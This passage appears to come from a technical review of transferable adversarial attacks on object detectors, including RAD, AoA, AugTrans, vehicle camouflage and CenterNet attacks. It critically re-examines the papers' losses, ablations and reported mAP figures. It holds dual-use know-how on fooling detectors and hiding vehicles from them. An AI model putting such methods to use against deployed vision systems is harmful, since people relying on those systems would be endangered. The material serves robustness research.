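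With a ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 5/255, AugTrans cut YOLOv5s's mAP on COCO from 32.6 to 2.06 and DETR's from 42.5 to 2.8. It also reduced DINO's to 5.4, although Winter and colleagues had found that noise attacks transfer poorly to that detector. Part of the reason may be that the DETR and DINO models in this test share the surrogate's ResNet-50 backbone.

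Most surprisingly, removing the RPN's objectness loss weakened the attack on YOLOv5s the most, even though YOLOv5s has no RPN and the plain objectness loss had transferred badly in TransRPN's ablation. On PASCAL VOC, the full attack left YOLOv5s with an mAP of 18.0 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The mAP was 22.0 without the box losses, 24.3 without the class loss, and 38.4 without the objectness loss. The transformations could explain why the objectness loss transferred better here than in TransRPN's ablation. The objectness loss also counts double in the sum, so removing it takes away more of the gradient than removing any other term.

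### Does it help to know where the objects are?

The best evidence comes from OSFD, because Ding and colleagues varied its parts one at a time. The table gives the average mAP of the seven target detectors when Faster R-CNN is the surrogate and every attack uses momentum.

| Loss | Transformations | Average mAP of targets |
|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | Ordinary random resizing | 0.147 |
| $k=3$ | None | 0.195 |
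| $k=3$ | Ordinary random resizing | 0.058 |
| $k=3$ | Object-aware resizing and blur | 0.062 |
| $k=3$ | Object-aware rotation and blur | 0.048 |
| $k=3$ | Object-aware rotation and resizing | 0.046 |
| $k=3$ | All three | 0.039 |

Going from no transformations to the full set lowers the average by 0.156. Ordinary random resizing, which uses no information about the objects, provides 0.137 of that drop, or 88%. Object-aware resizing with blur did slightly worse than ordinary resizing without blur. The remaining gain seems to come mostly from the rotation. Ding and colleagues did not test rotation around random points, so this gain may also be unrelated to the objects.

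The change from $k=1$ to $k=3$ helped much more, lowering the average from 0.147 to 0.058. It concentrates the attack on objects, because their features are the strongest, but it also pushes those features down, whereas the $k=1$ loss allows a change in either direction. A fair test of whether location matters would apply the same downward pressure evenly over the map.

The two ablations in AugTrans contradict each other, so it does not settle the matter. In the first, the attack without the new transformations leaves YOLOv5s with an accuracy of 13.2 on COCO. Adding rotation, resizing and noise in turn lowers this to 10.8, 7.5 and 6.1. The complete attack lowers it to 2.06, but the paper does not explain this last drop. In the second ablation, the same starting attack leaves YOLOv5s at 32.6, its accuracy on clean images, and adding only object-aware resizing lowers it just to 29.5.

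Pandey and colleagues also credit object awareness for AugTrans's lead over T-SEA, an attack that uses ordinary transformations. They report that T-SEA left YOLOv5s at 8.6, but elsewhere they give that figure for a different attack. Neither comparison isolates the effect of using the boxes, because AugTrans also has its own loss and kinds of noise.

Their test with predicted boxes is more useful because it shows that an attacker doesn't need labelled images. When they replaced the human annotations with the surrogate's own detections, YOLOv5s fell to 1.93 instead of 2.06, and DINO to 6.26 instead of 5.4, so small errors in the box locations make little difference.

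Some evidence suggests that concentrating the noise can help, at least when the attacker has the target model's weights. Yahn and colleagues let their attack learn a weight for each pixel and found that it performed 15% better on average than the unweighted version. But the heavily weighted pixels were not always on objects, and in one photograph they included the sky above a boat. Yahn and colleagues therefore criticise UEA for assuming that the proposals cover the pixels that matter.

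*Attack Anything* (2024) perturbs only the background. Its perturbations still disrupted detectors that the attacker had no access to, although some transferred well only between detectors of similar structure. This is consistent with UEA's choice of features, because an object's features also depend on the pixels around it. An attack can damage a dog's features by changing the grass around it, and optimizing a loss over the whole feature map can find such changes without a list of proposals.

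## Attacking explanation heat maps: RAD

An attacker can also target an explanation heat map, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. Relevance Attack on Detectors (RAD), which Chen and colleagues posted in 2020 and published in 2022, does this on the theory that different detectors rely on mostly the same pixels. RAD transferred better than every attack they compared it with. The heat maps may not be the reason, because RAD also averages gradients in a way that helps transfer, and later work on classifiers found that different networks depend on rather different pixels.

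### The idea on classifiers: Attack on Attention

Two members of the RAD team had already tried the idea on image classifiers. Their earlier paper, *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet*, bases its Attack on Attention (AoA) on the similarity between the heat maps that VGG19, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 produced for three photographs. The attack changes the surrogate's map to try to change the target's map as well.

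Let $h(x,y)$ be the map for image $x$ and class $y$, and $\lVert h\rVert_1$ the sum of its absolute values. The simplest loss, "suppress", minimises this sum for the correct class. Other versions compare the correct class with the runner-up through the difference between either the two sums or their logarithms. The final attack adds an ordinary classification loss to the logarithmic version. The table gives the percentage of images that four other classifiers got wrong, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

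| Loss | DenseNet121 | VGG19 | InceptionV3 | NASNetLarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss (PGD) | 67.8 | 54.2 | 38.7 | 28.4 |
| Suppress | 66.8 | 57.2 | 43.9 | 33.0 |
| Difference from runner-up | 50.2 | 49.8 | 34.1 | 21.7 |
| Difference of logarithms | 74.9 | 64.2 | 50.1 | 36.3 |
| Logarithms + classification (AoA) | 78.7 | 64.9 | 53.3 | 41.0 |

Attacking the map helps only if the loss has a suitable form. The plain difference did worse than PGD on all seven classifiers tested. The suppress loss, the closest to RAD, ranged from 1 point worse than PGD to 8 points better. Logarithms probably help because they measure relative change. If the correct class has a sum of 100 and the runner-up has 10, doubling the runner-up's sum changes the logarithmic loss as much as halving the correct class's sum does, but it changes the plain difference only a fifth as much.

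RAD also averages gradients over darker copies of the image, which helped about as much as changing the loss. Averaging raised PGD to 81.2% on DenseNet121 and 38.6% on NASNetLarge. AoA with averaging reached 90.5% and 57.9% on the same models.

### How relevance passes back through a network

Both attacks compute their maps by relevance propagation. After an ordinary forward pass, the method gives each output a starting amount of relevance and passes it back layer by layer to the pixels. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, give the share that unit $n$ of layer $l$ receives as

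$$R_n^{(l)} = \sum_m \frac{a_n\,w^+_{nm}}{\sum_{n'} a_{n'}\,w^+_{n'm}}\,R_m^{(l+1)}.$$

Here $a_n$ is the activation of unit $n$, and $w^+_{nm}$ is its weight to unit $m$ in the next layer, with negative weights set to zero. Suppose a unit with relevance 1 gets its input from three units with activations 2, 1 and 3, through weights 0.5, 3 and −1. The contributions are 1, 3 and −3. The rule ignores the negative contribution, so the first unit receives a relevance of 0.25, the second 0.75 and the third 0. A variant of the rule covers inputs that can be negative, such as the pixels.

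The starting amounts determine which prediction the map explains. Iwana and colleagues use the gradient of the target class's probability. If $y$ denotes the predicted probabilities, the target class $t$ starts with $y_t(1-y_t)$ and every other class $n$ starts with $-y_t y_n$. For example, if the classifier gives "dog" 0.7, "cat" 0.2 and "train" 0.1, the map for "dog" starts with 0.21, −0.14 and −0.07. The negative values remove much of the relevance of pixels that support "dog" and "cat" equally, while pixels that support only "dog" keep theirs.

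### From one class to many boxes

In a detector, a map for a single class score would cover only one box. Chen and colleagues choose a set $T$ of $m$ scores and compute one map for all of them, starting from

$$R_n^{(L)} = \begin{cases} y_n(1-y_n) & n\in T,\\[2pt] -\dfrac{1}{m}\,y_n\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_{t_i} & n\notin T.\end{cases}$$

With one score in $T$, this is the rule for classifiers. Suppose $T$ holds two scores, 0.9 and 0.6, and a score outside $T$ is 0.2. The starting amounts of relevance are then 0.09, 0.24 and −0.15. The more confident box gets less relevance because $y(1-y)$ is largest at 0.5. In RAD, this factor therefore shifts relevance towards target boxes with scores nearer 0.5, which can't happen in a classifier's map because it has only one target.

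RAD takes the 20 highest confidence scores at each step. Using 10 or 30 instead changed the results by less than half a point, and so did attacking every score above a threshold.

The choice between class scores and box coordinates mattered far more. Chen and colleagues tested RAD on each output before adding gradient averaging. On SSD512, attacking box size left an mAP of 26.0, attacking box position left 22.8, and attacking class left 18.1. On RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, attacking size left 31.9 and attacking class left 19.9. They suggest that class scores transfer better because detectors generally start from a backbone trained to classify images.

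### Why RAD lowers the map and not the scores

Chen and colleagues argue that the heat map mostly reflects the image and is similar in any well-trained detector, so disturbing the surrogate's map should also disturb the target's. Lowering the 20 scores directly would be simpler, but they argue that such an attack exploits peculiarities of the surrogate.

"Relevance Attack on Detectors" writes the loss as the map, $L(x)=h(x,T)$, without stating how the map's pixels are turned into one number. It can't be by a plain sum, because the propagation rule passes on all the relevance it receives, so the pixels would always add up to the total at the output, which depends only on the scores. Minimising that total would even push confident scores up, because $y(1-y)$ shrinks as $y$ approaches 1. Presumably the code adds up absolute values, as AoA does, or counts only positive relevance. In that case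 the loss also depends on how the relevance spreads over the image, and therefore on the activations in every layer.

The update combines gradients from four copies of the image, each half as bright as the one before:

$$g(x)=\frac14\sum_{i=0}^{3}\nabla_x L\big(x/2^i\big),\qquad x_{k+1}=\mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\!\left(x_k-\alpha\,\frac{g(x_k)}{\lVert g(x_k)\rVert_1/N}\right).$$

$N$ is the number of pixel values, so the update divides the gradient by its average magnitude. With a step $\alpha$ of 2, a pixel with a gradient of average magnitude moves by 2, and one with five times that magnitude moves by 10. PGD would move both by the same amount. RAD therefore concentrates its noise on the pixels with the strongest gradients, up to the budget.

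### Were the scores more than halved?

Chen and colleagues ran RAD on all 5,000 images of the COCO 2017 validation set, with YOLOv3 as the surrogate, 10 steps and a perturbation budget of 16. None of the eight targets shares YOLOv3's Darknet backbone. The table gives COCO's averaged mAP. The "resizing and noise" column is their control, in which they shrank each image as RAD does and added random noise.

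| Target | Clean | Resizing and noise | DAG | RAD without averaging | RAD | Accuracy lost to RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD512 | 29.3 | 24.9 | 20.8 | 18.1 | 14.6 | 50% |
| RetinaNet | 38.1 | 31.2 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.3 | 57% |
| Faster R-CNN | 40.7 | 31.6 | 23.4 | 20.5 | 17.0 | 58% |
| Mask R-CNN | 42.1 | 35.0 | 26.8 | 24.3 | 20.4 | 52% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 42.5 | 34.3 | 25.6 | 22.6 | 19.1 | 55% |
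| Cascade Mask R-CNN | 45.7 | 37.5 | 28.9 | 26.4 | 22.3 | 51% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | 46.9 | 38.8 | 31.0 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 49% |
| EfficientDet | 53.9 | 48.6 | 40.6 | 39.9 | 35.0 | 35% |

RAD more than halved the mAP of six of the eight detectors, not all eight as the abstract states, and for SSD512 it barely did so. Hybrid Task Cascade lost slightly less than half, and EfficientDet, the most accurate of the eight, kept almost two thirds of its mAP. At the looser IoU threshold of 0.5, only RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN lost more than half.

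The control, which applied only resizing and random noise, lowered RetinaNet's accuracy from 38.1 to 31.2, almost a third of the drop under RAD. Across the eight targets, the control accounts for 28 to 38% of the drop. Relative to the control, every target lost less than half its accuracy under RAD.

The control may be somewhat harsh, because its noise has a standard deviation of 9, while RAD's root-mean-square change is about 6.5. We also can't tell how much of the control's effect comes from shrinking the images, which makes small objects harder to find regardless of the noise. The size attack's 31.9 on RetinaNet looks poor compared with the control, since a detector attack should do more than random noise.

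All eight targets are convolutional, and RAD has since done little damage to detection transformers.

### Did DAG get the same help?

Averaging over darker copies lowered RetinaNet's score from 19.9 to 16.3 and EfficientDet's from 39.9 to 35.0. Blurring the gradient slightly weakened RAD on every target except SSD512, although it had made TI-FGSM the best transfer attack in the PRFA comparison.

This affects the comparison with DAG, the attack that mislabels every proposal. DAG's own update makes very faint noise, so Chen and colleagues replaced it with RAD's. The formula they cite, as printed, includes the averaged gradient, so DAG presumably used averaging too, but they don't say so explicitly. If it did, RAD's loss function gives it a lead of 6.5 points on RetinaNet and 5.6 on EfficientDet. If it didn't, the fair comparison is with RAD without averaging, and the lead shrinks to 2.9 and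 0.7 points. RAD is ahead on all eight targets either way.

RAD attacks the heat map and DAG attacks class scores, but they also differ in how many boxes they attack, since this version of DAG attacks 3,000. A cleaner test would use RAD's update to lower the same 20 class scores. The closest test in the paper is Dfool, which lowers the class scores of the boxes originally detected. It left RetinaNet at 29.2, only two points below the control. That favours attacking the map, but the paper mentions changing the update only for DAG, so Dfool may have had a weaker optimiser.

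An attack that trains a generator on paintings to fool the InceptionV3 classifier, without using a detector, came closer to RAD. It left RetinaNet at 21.3, did more damage than DAG on six of the eight targets, and tied with DAG on a seventh. RAD beat it on all eight targets, but the result shows, as Dispersion Reduction had, that a plain classifier can serve as the surrogate. Chen and colleagues claim to beat existing results by over 20%, which holds on five of the eight targets when RAD is compared with the best rival on each.

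RAD's results also depend heavily on the surrogate. When Chen and colleagues computed the noise on Mask R-CNN, Faster R-CNN still scored 26.5 and Hybrid Task Cascade 34.9, compared with 17.0 and 23.8 for noise from YOLOv3. Both targets share Mask R-CNN's ResNeXt-101 backbone. RetinaNet was also a poor surrogate for most targets, though its noise cut YOLOv3's score from 33.4 to 6.1. If detectors shared their heat maps, the choice of surrogate shouldn't matter so much.

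These figures may not be reliable, however. In a separate instance segmentation test, noise from Mask R-CNN cut Cascade Mask R-CNN's score for outlines from 39.4 to 11.1, but in the detection test the same network's score for boxes fell only from 45.7 to 33.1. The network draws each outline inside a box, so the two scores usually fall together, as they did for noise from YOLOv3. The two tests may have used different settings.

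### AOCO, a ready-made test set

Chen and colleagues published their altered images as Adversarial Objects in COntext (AOCO), which contains two versions of the 5,000 COCO validation images. The detection version has noise from YOLOv3 and images with a long side of 416 pixels. The segmentation version has noise from Mask R-CNN and images with a long side of 448 pixels. Anyone can run a detector on both COCO and AOCO and compare the scores without computing an attack.

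This is convenient, but a drop in score on AOCO mixes the effects of the noise and the smaller images, so a fair test also needs clean images at the same size. A good score shows only that noise from one old surrogate transfers badly to the detector, not that the detector would withstand noise made for it.

DAmageNet, the corresponding set for classifiers, illustrates the problem. Its 50,000 images contain noise generated by using AoA against VGG19, and all 13 ordinary classifiers in the paper misclassified more than 85% of them. A ResNeXt-101 classifier with built-in defences misclassified 35.4%, only slightly more than its 32.2% on clean images. An attacker with that network's weights could probably raise its error rate well above 35.4%.

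### Do different networks rely on the same pixels?

The AoA and RAD papers show examples of the maps but do not measure how similar they are. Iwana and colleagues had already found that their maps for VGG16, ResNet-152 and DenseNet121 looked alike, but those for InceptionV3 were very sparse.

In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) tested the premise more directly on 15 image classifiers of five designs. For each image and classifier, they searched for a minimal sufficient set of pixels, meaning a small set that still produces the original label when all other pixels are blank. They compared these sets using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas and ranges from 0 for sets that don't overlap to 1 for identical sets. The average between the best classifiers of each design was only 0.14 to 0.30.

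Some of this is due to the sets' different sizes. EVA Giant, a large transformer, needed about 5% of the image, while Inception V4 needed about 23%. Even if the smaller set always lay inside the larger, their score would be only about 0.38. Two sets of these sizes placed at random would score about 0.09. The measured score was 0.14, much closer to chance than to the 0.38 maximum.

The result is evidence against the premise but does not refute it. An image can contain several sufficient sets, and Kelly and colleagues compared only the top-ranked one, so two classifiers may be able to use the same pixels but rank them differently. Designs may also differ in how they combine evidence. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) reports that some networks base a decision on many patches jointly, so that losing a few lowers confidence without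 changing the label. It finds this less often in networks with batch normalisation, which is common in convolutional designs.

Even if the networks use different pixels, their relevance maps may look alike because of how relevance propagation works. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) showed in *When Explanations Lie* that maps made with the rule above hardly depend on the network's later layers. Each step of the rule multiplies the relevance by a non-negative matrix, and multiplying by many such matrices turns almost any starting point into the same pattern.

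A tiny network with two units in each layer shows the effect. Suppose unit A passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while unit B passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. After four such layers, the first pixel receives 57.5% of the relevance that began at A and 56.7% of the relevance that began at B, so the map is nearly the same whichever output it is supposed to explain.

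Sixt and colleagues also found that, in VGG16 and ResNet-50, maps for the correct class and for a random class were almost identical. The maps stayed similar even after random numbers replaced the weights of some convolutional layers, and they mostly highlighted low-level features such as outlines. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) traces this insensitivity to the way several such methods filter out negative values.

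Iwana and colleagues use negative starting amounts to make the maps more specific. Sixt and colleagues did not test this method, but they found that two similar ones, which also subtract relevance for other classes, do not fix the underlying problem. RAD's version may cancel less of the shared pattern because its starting amounts no longer have to add up to zero. In the two-box example, they add up to 0.18.

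RAD might then be, in effect, a feature attack. If its map depends mainly on early layers, suppressing the map disturbs the edges and textures that those layers detect, and many backbones detect similar ones. That would explain how noise generated with a Darknet backbone could harm ResNet and VGG16 detectors, even though they rely on different pixels.

RAD's results don't entirely fit this explanation. If the starting point made no difference, a map for box size should have worked as well as one for class, but the size attack barely worked. In a convolutional network, relevance also converges more slowly between distant parts of the image, so the map can still show where the chosen boxes are. To separate these explanations, one could run RAD on a YOLOv3 with random weights in its last layers, keeping the same 20 outputs. If the noise transferred as well as before, the map's usefulness probably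 wouldn't come from what the detector had learned about objects.

### Separable attention: camouflage for vehicles

*Transferable Physical Attack against Object Detection with Separable Attention* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2022) uses a different heat map to design painted patterns that hide a vehicle. The method weights each feature channel by how strongly the detection score responds to it, sums the channels and keeps the positive part. The resulting map comes from gradients, so it avoids the convergence that Sixt and colleagues described. The method combines maps from several layers because small objects can vanish from the coarser ones.

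The attack separates the map into the vehicle, $S_f$, and the background, $S_b$. Apart from terms for smoothness and printable colours, it minimises

$$L=\alpha_1\big(\bar S_f-\bar S_b\big)+\alpha_2\left(\frac{\varphi(S_f)}{\bar S_f}-\frac{\varphi(S_b)}{\bar S_b}\right),$$

where a bar marks the average over a region and $\varphi$ is the average of its 100 highest values. The $\alpha_1$ part lowers the map on the vehicle and raises it elsewhere. The $\alpha_2$ part flattens the peaks on the vehicle and sharpens those in the background.

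Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the patterns in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 3,600 images taken from distances of 10 to 50. The table gives AP in percent for patterns made on YOLOv3. FCA is an earlier vehicle camouflage that they reproduced under the same conditions.

| Pattern | Faster R-CNN | SSD | YOLOv5 | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1 | 84.3 | 85.1 | 90.3 |
| FCA | 62.1 | 31.5 | 76.3 | 63.7 |
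| Vehicle part of loss only | 28.2 | 26.6 | 69.1 | 68.9 |
| Background part of loss only | 70.7 | 20.8 | 77.1 | 68.1 |
| Both parts | 20.6 | 28.2 | 70.7 | 68.0 |

The full loss worked very well on Faster R-CNN but not on YOLOv5 or on Deformable DETR, a detection transformer, where FCA did better. The best loss also depended on the target detector. Raising the background had little effect on Faster R-CNN but was the most effective option against SSD. This suggests that the detectors do not all share one kind of map, since the same change to it should then have been best for each.

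Averaging also helped here, raising the share of successful attacks by about 20 percentage points in tests by Zhang and colleagues. They compute the map on randomly flipped, shifted and resized copies of the image, align the results and average them. They don't report a test on a vehicle covered in a random pattern, the counterpart of the plain grey patch in the invisibility-patch experiments, so we can't tell how much of the effect any unusual paint would produce.

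They also criticize RAD for needing a second class to compare with, which would rule it out for a detector that finds only vehicles. AoA's logarithmic loss has this requirement, but RAD as published uses a single map. With a one-class detector, though, RAD could subtract only the scores of other boxes.

### BlackCAtt: finding the pixels by asking the target

BlackCAtt, the attack in *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025), needs no surrogate. It finds the important pixels by querying the target itself, so it doesn't assume that detectors agree on which pixels matter. It uses the same search tool as Kelly and colleagues. The tool divides the image into four parts and blanks out every combination of them. When the parts left visible are enough to preserve the detection, it divides those parts further. It repeats this from different starting divisions, ranks the pixels and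 adds them back in order until the detection returns. BlackCAtt then changes only the pixels that were added back.

The set was at least partly outside the object's box in 62% of images for YOLOv11 and 63% for the detection transformer RT-DETR. The figure for Faster R-CNN is 75%, but this is less certain because the published breakdown adds up to more than 100%. Navaratnarajah and colleagues conclude that detectors rely on an object's surroundings. That is probably true, but these percentages include images where only one pixel of the set was outside the box. For confident YOLOv11 detections, an average of over 90% of the set was inside. A single change to the inside pixels removed the detection in 7.8% of cases, compared with 3.3% for the outside pixels.

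The full attack did better. Its three variants used only the target's boxes and labels, kept visible distortion within a limit, and removed 28 to 33% of YOLOv11's detections, compared with 10% for random noise around the edge of the box. RT-DETR was the hardest of the three detectors to fool.

Restricting attacks to the causal pixels made them more compact but slightly less successful. When Navaratnarajah and colleagues restricted Square Attack, an existing query-based method, to these pixels, it changed about 7% of the image instead of 99%, and its success at removing detections from YOLOv11 fell from 27.7% to 24.0%. Finding the pixels takes about 2,125 queries per image, while the restriction saved Sparse-RS, another query-based attack, only about 160 queries on average. Finding them is therefore worthwhile only if the attacker doesn't need to keep the number of queries low to avoid detection,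 or reuses the pixels for several attacks.

BlackCAtt computes and tests each attack on the same detector, so its results can't show whether attacks on shared pixels transfer. But the same tool could be used to test RAD's premise on detectors. Navaratnarajah and colleagues computed sufficient sets for three detectors of very different design, but used the Dice coefficient only to compare each set with the detector's own box. Comparing the sets with one another would show how much the pixels that matter overlap across detectors.

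## Attacks made on a detector without prior boxes: CenterNet

Noise computed on CenterNet, an anchor-free detector from 2019 with neither prior boxes nor an RPN, transferred to Faster R-CNN and, more weakly, to SSD. If attacks transferred because detectors share a weakness in their candidate boxes, this noise should have done little harm to either detector. A surrogate evidently doesn't need prior boxes, but it is much harder to tell whether leaving them out improves transfer.

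### A heat map of object centres

*Objects as Points* (Zhou, Wang and Krähenbühl, 2019) represents each object by the centre of its box. For a 512 by 512 pixel image, its detector, CenterNet, produces a grid of 128 by 128 points and gives every point a score between 0 and 1 for each class. The scores for one class form that class's heat map. This map is the detector's own prediction, unlike the explanation heat maps that RAD attacks. At each point, the network also predicts a width, a height and a small shift that corrects for the coarse grid.

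CenterNet then finds the peaks in each map, which are points that score at least as high as their eight neighbours. It keeps the top 100 peaks and turns each into a box. It doesn't use non-maximum suppression, because each object should have only one peak.

The points around a peak usually have high scores too, because of how the network learns. The training target for each map is 1 at an object's centre and falls off around it as

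$$Y=\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance from the centre in grid points and $\sigma$ depends on the object's size. Away from the centre, the training loss multiplies the penalty for a high score by $(1-Y)^4$. With $\sigma=2$, the point next to the centre has a $Y$ of 0.88, so its penalty is only about 1/5,000 of the penalty far from any object. Two points away, it is still only about a fortieth. The network therefore has little reason to keep these scores low.

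### Why the neighbours take over

Suppose the "dog" map has a score of 0.90 at the centre of the dog and 0.75 one point to the right. If an attack lowers only the first score to 0.05, the second point becomes the peak. CenterNet then outputs almost the same box, shifted about four pixels to the right. For a box 100 pixels square, the IoU with the original is still 0.92. SSD's boxes replace one another in much the same way.

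Liao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Adversarial Examples for Anchor Free Object Detection*, attacked only the points that CenterNet had detected. They pushed all of them into wrong classes, but CenterNet still found the objects and its mAP barely fell. In some images, it detected the object from a neighbouring point instead. In others, new peaks appeared at the centres of a person's upper and lower halves. A box around half a person would barely reach an IoU of 0.5, but a full-sized box centred on one half would reach 0.6 and still count as correct on PASCAL VOC.

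Another possible reason is that CenterNet processes each class's map separately, so a point that scores 0.6 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog" can produce both a cat and a dog detection. An attack therefore has to lower the correct class's score, not just change which class scores highest.

### Gathering the points of a class

Liao and colleagues' solution, the category-wise attack, collects all the important points of a class into one list. A point is included if it scores above 0.1 for its most likely class. CenterNet usually shows a detection only above 0.3, so the list also includes points that are too weak to produce a detection now but could produce one later. If the image shows ten people, the points on all ten go into the same list. *Attacking Important Pixels for Anchor-free Detectors* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023) later extended the attack. (DAG's lead author is a different Xie.)

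When Xie and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.3, the share of accuracy that the dense attack removed fell by more than 10 percentage points. They measured this drop on the surrogate, so it doesn't support their further claim that runner-up points improve transfer.

Both papers present attacking a whole class at once as an advance on DAG. Each DAG step attacks every proposal that the detector still labels correctly, although Liao and colleagues say it attacks only one. Xie and colleagues' ablations vary the thresholds, mask size and noise strength, but not the grouping by class, so the benefit of grouping is unknown.

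### The dense attack

The dense version is a form of projected gradient descent. Let $\ell_j$ be the sum of the classification losses over the listed points of class $j$. Each step computes

$$g_j=\frac{\nabla_x \ell_j}{\lVert\nabla_x \ell_j\rVert_\infty},\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t+\frac{\varepsilon}{30}\,\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_j g_j\Big).$$

Dividing each class's gradient by its largest entry stops one class from dominating the others. Suppose a pixel's gradient is 40 for "dog", where the largest entry is 200, and −3 for "cup", where the largest entry is 10. The scaled values are 0.2 and −0.3, so the pixel moves in the direction that harms detection of the cup. Without scaling, the larger gradient for "dog" would have determined the direction.

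After each step, the attack runs CenterNet again and drops every point whose most likely class has changed or whose score is no longer above 0.1. It stops when the lists are empty or after 30 steps.

The budget is 5% of the pixel range, or about 13 on the 0–255 scale, but the reported root-mean-square change is only about 1.3, about a fifth of RAD's. The attack evidently tends to stop after a few steps, as soon as it fools the surrogate. Stopping early keeps the noise faint but probably also limits transfer.

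### The sparse attack

The sparse version tries to change as few pixels as possible. It starts with the class whose points have the highest total score and computes a temporary dense perturbation that defeats those points, giving an image $x^B$. Near $x^B$, it treats the boundary between the correct and wrong classes as a flat plane,

$$w^{\top}(x-x^B)=0,$$

where $w$ is the gradient, scaled to length 1, of the wrong classes' scores minus the correct class's scores. The entries of $w$ show which pixel values matter most for crossing the boundary.

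The attack then discards the dense perturbation, returns to the image it started from and moves towards the plane by changing one pixel value at a time, beginning with the one that has the largest entry in $w$. Suppose the image is 100 units short of the plane and the largest entry is 0.8. The corresponding pixel value would have to rise by 125 to reach the plane. If it can rise by only 60 before reaching 255, it covers 48 units and leaves 52. If the next entry is 0.5, changing a second pixel value by 104 covers the rest. The attack then updates the list and repeats the process until no points remain or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. On PASCAL VOC with a DLA34 backbone, this took 117 seconds per image, compared with 1.2 seconds for the dense attack.

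It isn't clear how sparse the result is. Xie and colleagues report that the attack changed about 0.3% of pixels in this setting. Given their figure for the overall size of the noise, each changed pixel would have moved by only about 2 on the 0 to 255 scale. Such a small change would be unlikely to survive JPEG compression, yet this attack transferred best after compression. The 18 sample images in an earlier preprint, *Category-wise Attack* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2020), have 2 to 12% of their pixels changed, so the published averages may be too low.

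### What transferred on PASCAL VOC

Xie and colleagues computed the attacks on two versions of CenterNet, one with a ResNet18 backbone and one with DLA34, a network with many connections between its layers. They saved the altered images as JPEG files and reloaded them before testing other detectors. The table gives mAP on a scale from 0 to 1. Bold values are for attacks tested on the same surrogate they were computed on, and were apparently measured before JPEG compression.

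| Attack | Surrogate | CenterNet, ResNet18 | CenterNet, DLA34 | CenterNet, ResNet101 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| DAG | Faster R-CNN | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.72 | **0.05** | 0.72 |
| Sparse | CenterNet, ResNet18 | **0.06** | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Sparse | CenterNet, DLA34 | 0.42 | **0.11** | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Dense | CenterNet, ResNet18 | **0.07** | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
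| Dense | CenterNet, DLA34 | 0.50 | **0.05** | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

The sparse attack made on the DLA34 version cut Faster R-CNN's score from 0.71 to 0.44, a loss of 38%. This Faster R-CNN has a VGG16 backbone, so it shares neither prior boxes nor a backbone with the surrogate. SSD lost only 16%, and Xie and colleagues list weak transfer to SSD as a limitation. They suggest that SSD depends less on the points important for CenterNet's detections. Image size may also matter, as it may have for TransRPN.

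The ResNet18 version was a worse surrogate than the DLA34 version for both attacks. Even against CenterNet with ResNet101, a backbone from the same family, the sparse attack left mAP at 0.61 with ResNet18 as the surrogate, compared with 0.53 with DLA34. The gap was much wider on COCO, where the target was CornerNet, an anchor-free detector that finds the corners of boxes. The sparse attack cut CornerNet's mAP from 0.43 to 0.12 with DLA34, but only to 0.35 with ResNet18.

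The reported noise strength is almost the same for both surrogates, so it doesn't explain the difference. Liao and colleagues guess in their preprint that more accurate detectors are better surrogates because their heat maps are more concentrated on the objects. They support this with heat maps for a single photograph of dogs.

Xie and colleagues also restricted the dense noise to 60-pixel squares around the listed points, which covered about a third of the image. Transfer improved slightly on all four targets with both surrogates. With ResNet18, for example, Faster R-CNN's mAP fell to 0.55 instead of 0.61. The loss and budget were the same, so this tests the effect of location more directly than UEA or AugTrans did. But noise restricted by a second mask, which used gradients from four layers to select the objects more precisely, transferred no better than unmasked noise on any target, and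 often slightly worse. Concentrating the noise may help a little, but the evidence is weak.

### JPEG compression and the comparison with DAG

In the table, DAG is very effective on its own surrogate and has almost no effect on other detectors. Much of this difference comes from JPEG compression. The 2021 paper also reports results on the surrogates after compression, where DAG lowers the score of its own Faster R-CNN only from 0.71 to 0.60. Compression had therefore removed most of the noise's effect before the images were tested on other detectors. DAG also transferred weakly in its original paper, so compression isn't the only reason for its poor results.

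Compression weakened the dense attack only slightly, raising the DLA34 surrogate's mAP from 0.05 to 0.07. It weakened the sparse attack much more, with mAP on the same surrogate rising from 0.11 to 0.41.

Compression also distorts the papers' measure of transfer, which is the fraction of its accuracy that the target loses divided by the fraction that the surrogate loses. For the sparse attack from DLA34 to Faster R-CNN, the 2021 paper gives a ratio of 0.82 and the 2023 paper gives 0.44, although Faster R-CNN's mAP under attack is 0.44 in both. The 2021 ratio is higher because it uses the surrogate's result after compression, which weakened the attack. The attacked mAP is a better guide, although the clean scores also differ between the papers, with SSD starting at 0.77 in 2021 and 0.74 in 2023.

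### Does a surrogate need prior boxes?

The Faster R-CNN result is enough to show that it does not. OSFD also supports this conclusion, since it transferred about equally well from an anchor-free surrogate and from Faster R-CNN.

The dense attack's lead over DAG could come from any of several differences besides the choice of detector. DAG and the category-wise attacks use different losses, backbones and stopping rules. The dense attack's noise was also about 1.6 times as strong as DAG's and survived JPEG compression much better. The table therefore doesn't establish that CenterNet is a better surrogate than Faster R-CNN, or that prior boxes hinder transfer.

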